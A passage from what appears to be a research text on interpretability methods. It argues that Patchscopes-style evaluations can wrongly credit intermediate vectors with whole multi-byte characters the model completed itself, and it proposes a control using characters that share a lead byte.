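The same thing can happen inside a character. An intermediate vector might encode only that the next character begins with the byte E5. After writing E5, the model needs two continuation bytes to produce valid text, and it can choose them based on what usually follows E5 or on the rest of the prompt. The output is a complete Han character, and a reader could easily take all of it as the layer's content, although the vector determined only the first of its three bytes.

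Patchscopes evaluations can make such accidents more likely to count as correct. Li and colleagues followed the usual procedure of inserting the vector at each layer of the writing model in turn and accepting an answer if it appears in any output. This gives more than thirty attempts per vector, so a character that the model supplied itself has many chances to match the expected one. When they used one source layer and one insertion layer, Llama's accuracy was between 4% and 22%.

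A control could test whether the later bytes come from the inserted vector or from the model completing the lead byte on its own. The researcher would choose pairs of characters that the tokenizer splits and that share a lead byte, then insert the vector for each character into the same prompt. If the model completes both in the same way, the later bytes come from the model. If the later bytes change with the vector, and do so more often than with vectors from unrelated prompts, the layer the vector came from holds information about the whole character. The researcher needs only to fix one insertion layer in advance and record the probability of each continuation byte with and without the vector.
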